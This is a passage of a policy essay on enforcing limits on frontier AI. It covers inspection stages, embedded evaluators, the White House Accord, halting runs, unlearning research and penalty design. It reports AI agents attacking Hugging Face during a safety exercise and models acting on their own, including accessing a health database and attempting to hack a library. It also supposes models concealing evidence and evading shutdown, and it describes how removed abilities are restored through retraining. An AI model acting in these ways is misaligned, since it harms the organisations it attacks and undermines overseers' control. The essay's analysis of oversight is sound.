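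A ceiling that rises as safeguards improve lies between the two. Pachocki's common limits work this way, and OpenAI's leaders generalized the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, quotes the proposal in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for "evolving limits" and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

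That is too harsh if an independent judge decides when the safeguards are sufficient. A demanding judge could hold the ceiling for years, making it work much like the prohibition OpenAI has avoided proposing. If the judge were lenient, or the companies judged themselves, the ceiling would rise about as fast as the companies could train new models. Parekh notes that OpenAI names no role for government or means of enforcement.

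## Enforcing the line: inspection, halting, removal and penalties

Over time, an enforcer learns more about a model but has less power to stop it. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer from the earlier examples, starts training a model in January that will turn out to cross a prohibited line. The table assumes the law gives inspectors access at every stage.

| Stage | When | What an enforcer can see | What an enforcer can do |
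|---|---|---|---|
| Planned run | January | Chip and power contracts, Larch's own forecast | Refuse permission or set conditions |
| Training | February to May | Computing used, early tests, saved copies of the unfinished model | Stop the run and lock away the saved copies |
| Internal use | June to September | Logs of what the agents do, full tests with tools | Cut the model off from research, the internet or all staff |
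| Release | October | The product, customers' complaints, incident reports | Order Larch to switch it off |
| Modification by others | From December, when Larch publishes the weights | Altered copies on public websites | Have websites delete copies, prosecute people who keep them |

Refusing permission in January does Larch little harm, but nobody can know then what the model will be able to do. Inspectors can test it thoroughly by October, but by then hundreds of firms may depend on it.

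A rule that starts at release comes too late for a ban on development, though it can work for hiring software, which harms nobody until an employer uses it. If Larch's model crosses the line in April, inspectors who first see it in October are six months late, and Larch's agents have spent four of those months working on the next model. If the prohibited ability doubles every four months, Larch may already have a system twice as capable as the one the inspectors are testing. A model can also do harm before it has any customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and a thief can steal the weights as soon as the developer saves a copy.

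The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that the British laws that could cover AI apply mainly at deployment, and that regulators can neither test a system before release nor block it. The committee's chair is Alex Sobel, the MP whose bill would ban superintelligence. In the United States, the new agency that Sanders and Casar propose would monitor leading systems "at all stages of the lifecycle".

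### Evaluators inside the company

Inspectors need to be inside the company to follow a model through training. Anthropic began trying this in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Most of METR's eleven-week study of acceleration took place before Anthropic's announcement.

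Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. These conversations could be especially useful for enforcing a ban, because a test result depends on the tools the testers used. After a test in April, for example, an engineer may mention that a better tool has since doubled the model's score.

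Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can still require METR to leave out certain sensitive findings. METR could therefore tell the public that a risk is high but have to withhold the reasons. It has already had to withhold much of its evidence on acceleration.

A month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit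 would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

METR's public criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. METR's lack of authority is a bigger problem for a ban. An evaluator who works by invitation can inform the public, but stopping a training run requires powers that the company can't withdraw.

Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. It has brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in models reaching the market. A regulator could reduce such conflicts by charging developers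 a fee and choosing the evaluators itself.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

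The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in early December. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force.

| What each company should have | Due |
|---|---|
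| A team of its own staff that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company rules that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the purpose of the controls as "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." The controls would address incidents like the Hugging Face attack, but they wouldn't limit how capable a model may become. A company could therefore keep every promise while building a system that a ban would forbid. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord could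 still help a future regulator, which would otherwise have to find and train people who know these companies' systems.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees can reveal what no test would show, such as an undeclared training run or a result a manager told them to leave out. On 13 October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told British MPs why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of four leading companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, who depend on the company for a salary, but their knowledge soon goes out of date.

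Automation may also reduce the number of witnesses. If AI agents do most of the work, a project that once needed 200 engineers might need only ten, and a manager could choose those ten for their loyalty. Inspectors would then have to rely more on records of what the agents did.

Incident reports are also weak evidence because legal deadlines for reporting normally run from the day a company discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully has less to report. In a lawsuit filed in November, Public Citizen and other groups allege that, after the Hugging Face attack, several companies investigated dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other cases in which models had acted on their own. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) gives examples including access to an Australian government healthcare database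 and an attempt to hack a university's digital library.

Inspectors could measure how much a company misses by planting harmless test incidents, much as airports send fake weapons through security. If they planted 20 and Larch's staff found 12, Larch's detection rate would be 60%. If Larch had also reported 30 real incidents, the true number would be about 50:

30 / 0.6 = 50

The estimate assumes that real incidents are as easy to notice as planted ones. It would be too low if a capable model concealed evidence of what it did.

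### Who can stop a training run

Stopping a training run is technically easy. Engineers often have to interrupt runs, and they save copies of the model so that they can restart. If each chip costs $2 an hour, leaving 16,000 of them idle for two weeks costs about $11 million, and Larch could use them for something else in the meantime. Giving somebody outside the company the right to order a stop is harder.

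The order has to restrict saved copies of the model as well as the chips. If a regulator halted only pretraining, Larch could take the latest saved copy, improve it with reinforcement learning, give it better tools and put it to work on AI research. A model that has finished 90% of its training may already be over the line.

#### Regulators

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI safety, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee calls on the government to close all ten, which would in effect require a regulator with the power to pause or ban a model. At present, the AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation. The committee warns that this cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor action when the institute and a company disagree about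 safety.

The report lists weak controls on training and internal use as a separate gap, so regulating deployment alone would not be enough. It also acknowledges that most leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep Larch's product out of the UK but could not stop Larch from training it in Texas.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. The United States has no regulator with a published power to halt training, though officials may be acting informally. In a blog post, *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, Vonk (2026) mentions in passing that the US government "pulled" Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. This is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation that the administration has been blocking releases without specifying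 its criteria.

A regulator with the power to halt a run will sometimes be wrong, and American drug law offers one way to limit the damage. The Food and Drug Administration can immediately put a trial of an experimental medicine on "clinical hold", but must give the company its reasons in writing within 30 days. An AI regulator could similarly halt a run on reasonable suspicion, but would have to convince a judge to extend the halt.

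#### Courts

Some campaigners have asked a judge to act without waiting for a new law. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets judges order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint names five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. As of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

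Much of the evidence is the companies' own warnings. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such statements help show that the defendants knew of the danger, but not that building a powerful model breaks any existing law. Private plaintiffs under this statute must also show that they lost money or property. If the nonprofits overcame both problems, the judge would still need to define the forbidden systems clearly enough for the companies to obey the order. The suit may be more useful as a source of evidence, since the plaintiffs could demand internal documents if it goes ahead.

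#### The companies themselves

OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run show that companies can stop expensive work during a close race. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted Anthropic's delay, and the company said it would wait longer if necessary. But each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and neither agreed to let an outsider judge whether it was ready.

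A joint halt would be stronger but may be illegal. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Within two months, the same companies faced both this suit and another over their refusal to stop. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law requiring the halt would largely solve that problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a private agreement.

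### Deleting one ability

Sanders and Casar want their agency to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. If removal worked reliably, Larch could keep a useful model and lose only the forbidden abilities.

The simplest method is to train the model to refuse certain requests, but this leaves the ability in place. *Unlearning* goes further by adjusting the weights until the model does badly on a chosen subject. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to check whether the knowledge is gone. They made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of retraining, so much of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

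Researchers later found that the ability can come back very quickly. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. Each step is a single update to the weights, and a full training run has many thousands.

Keeping the subject out of the training data from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model resisted attempts to teach it the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. Its other abilities did not measurably suffer. However, the model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, so a search tool could restore part of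 what the filter removed.

Data has to be filtered before training, so if inspectors found a forbidden ability in June, Larch would have to start again. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative. The developer suppresses the ability in the trained model, adds noise to a copy of its weights, and trains that copy to imitate the suppressed model's answers. On simple language and arithmetic tasks, this was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computing. For a run that originally lasted 69 days, it would take about 41 to 55 days if the method worked as well on a leading model.

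Another approach is to confine a subject to certain weights during training and delete those weights afterwards. Shilov and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond Data Filtering* by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Further training could still restore the knowledge, but it took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

These results mostly concern knowledge of a subject, which a developer can identify in text. The sponsors' two examples, hacking and evading a shutdown command, don't fit that description well. Hacking uses the same programming skill that lets a model find and repair flaws. Evading shutdown depends mainly on a model's tendencies, and almost any capable programming agent has the knowledge to attempt it. The ability to automate AI research would be even harder to remove, because it combines coding, statistics and planning,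 which are much of what customers pay for.

Inspectors should therefore check a removal by trying to reverse it. A law could set a budget for the attempt, such as 1% of the original training compute, and require the ability to stay below the trigger throughout. Passing would show only that the ability is hard to restore within that budget. That may be enough for a model on Larch's own servers, where staff can block further training, but it protects much less once other people have the weights.

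### Recalling or destroying a whole model

A model with 120 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. If Larch publishes such a model in December and a regulator orders its withdrawal in January, Larch can delete its own copy and websites can take down theirs. But nobody knows who has already downloaded the model. Software that searches for exact copies will also miss a version whose owner has changed a few weights.

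An order could still reduce the harm. The largest models need many expensive chips, so most people run them through cloud companies, which a regulator can inspect. This protection disappears for models small enough to run on a home computer, and it weakens as hardware gets cheaper. *Guardrails for growth* lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. One safeguard would be a waiting period before publication in which independent teams retrain the model and give it new tools, as its future users would.

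Destruction is more practical while a company still has the only copies. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Destroying a general-purpose model would also mean finding backups, partly trained copies and any smaller models that had learned from its outputs.

Larch's researchers would still know how to rebuild the model. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $17 million a year later and under $3 million after two years. Destroying the weights delays its return, but a lasting ban would also require monitoring the people and companies that know how to build it.

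### Penalties that don't discourage testing

Severe penalties can make a company less willing to find out what its model can do. Suppose Larch has a model worth $2 billion and suspects that it is over the line. If Larch tests it properly and reports the result, it loses the model and pays a fine F. If it avoids testing, an inspector catches it with probability q, and it then loses the model and pays a fine P. In billions of dollars, honesty is cheaper only if:

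2 + F < q × (2 + P)

If the law sets the same fine for both, honesty can never be cheaper, however large the fine, because q is less than 1. The law therefore has to treat the honest company better. The table shows how large the fine for avoiding the test has to be.

| Chance of catching a company that avoids the test | No fine for an honest report | $1 billion fine for an honest report |
|---|---|---|
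| 10% | $18 billion | $28 billion |
| 25% | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 80% | $0.5 billion | $1.75 billion |

Larch had revenue of $600 million last year, so it could hardly pay $18 billion. Frequent inspections would do more than a fine that large. The calculation leaves out conscience and the danger to the company itself, both of which are reasons to test. It also leaves out prison sentences. A long one, such as the 20 years in the Sanders and Casar bill, would frighten an executive more than a company fine, but it would also give the executive a stronger reason not to ask for a test result.

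A law can require tests, but inspectors can't fully observe the effort that good elicitation takes. Larch could run every required test with mediocre prompts and too little computing time. The law therefore also needs to give Larch an incentive to get accurate results.

One way to do so is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from punishment if they meet stated conditions. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. For AI, a legislature could combine a safe harbour with graded penalties:

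| What the developer did | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Found the ability, stopped and reported it promptly | Gives up or repairs the model, with no further penalty |
| Tested to the required standard but missed the ability | Must stop, and pays for closer inspection |
| Skipped tests or deliberately ran them badly | Large fine and a temporary ban on big training runs |
| Hid a result or carried on after finding it | Criminal prosecution |

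The main objection to protecting developers who honestly report an overshoot is that they could train ever closer to the line, knowing they were protected. They would still lose what they had spent on the model, which is a substantial penalty for a large run. The protection could also expire after a second overshoot within a few years. It should not cover a company that published the weights before testing the model, because by then a prompt report can no longer prevent the harm.

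Punishment after a disaster is a poor substitute for these earlier penalties. The Public Citizen complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's securities filing that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. No fine could compensate the victims of such an incident, and a larger fine would do little to deter a company already facing bankruptcy.

### Small violations between rivals

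Governments that agree on a limit face another version of capability creep. The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the example of a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, then goes deeper. No single step seems worth a confrontation, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling called this "salami tactics", because the child takes what he wants one slice at a time.

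Suppose two rival countries agree that no model may score above 160 on a shared ability index, and that the test has an error of about two points. One country trains a model that scores 162 and blames the error. The other, afraid of falling behind, allows a model that scores 164. If each keeps exceeding its rival by two points, the leading model will score 180 after ten moves. On Epoch AI's public index, 20 points is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. This could happen without either government planning it, since each could sincerely believe that it was only keeping up.

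The threat to end the agreement doesn't prevent a series of small violations, because ending it is too severe a response to any one of them. If leaving would harm a government as much as a ten-point violation, the government will tolerate a two-point one. It will face the same choice at the next violation, when the earlier ones are already in the past.

Good measurements alone don't ensure enforcement. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67%, a far more exact limit than any in AI. In July 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement, Iran enriched to about 4.5%. It reached 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April. International inspectors reported the changes. The agreement let its members restore UN sanctions through a procedure that no veto could block, but European governments did not start it until August 2025. One reason to wait was that the sanctions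 were an all-or-nothing response, though the governments had other reasons, including hopes for a new deal.

Schelling suggested a remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). When the danger comes from many steps added together, a threat tied to each step can be more believable than one large threat tied to a particular point. In the AI example, the treaty could require a country to shut down 5% of its AI chips for three months for every point above 160, or 10% for a two-point violation. Because the penalty would be automatic, no leader would have to decide whether a particular violation was worth a crisis.

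Automatic responses will sometimes punish a country for a measurement error. That is tolerable if each response is small and ends by itself, but much less so if it includes sanctions that take years to lift. The treaty could also start the responses at 158, so that a country at the edge of the permitted range could not blame measurement error. A country might refuse to shut down its chips, but that would be an open breach, much harder to dismiss than two points on a test.

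The rivals would also need to trust the score. Both could contribute secret questions to the test and send inspectors to watch the other's models being tested. Repeated tests would reduce random error, but they would not reveal a model that the host country had hidden. Sharing the questions would also be risky because each side would learn which abilities the other was most worried about.

The United States and China have agreed on much less than this. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. She also reported that China, in its account of the talks, called for AI to stay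 "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

The incident channel could help one government explain that an escaped system was an accident rather than an attack. The governments have not announced a limit on ability, a shared test or a response to violations.
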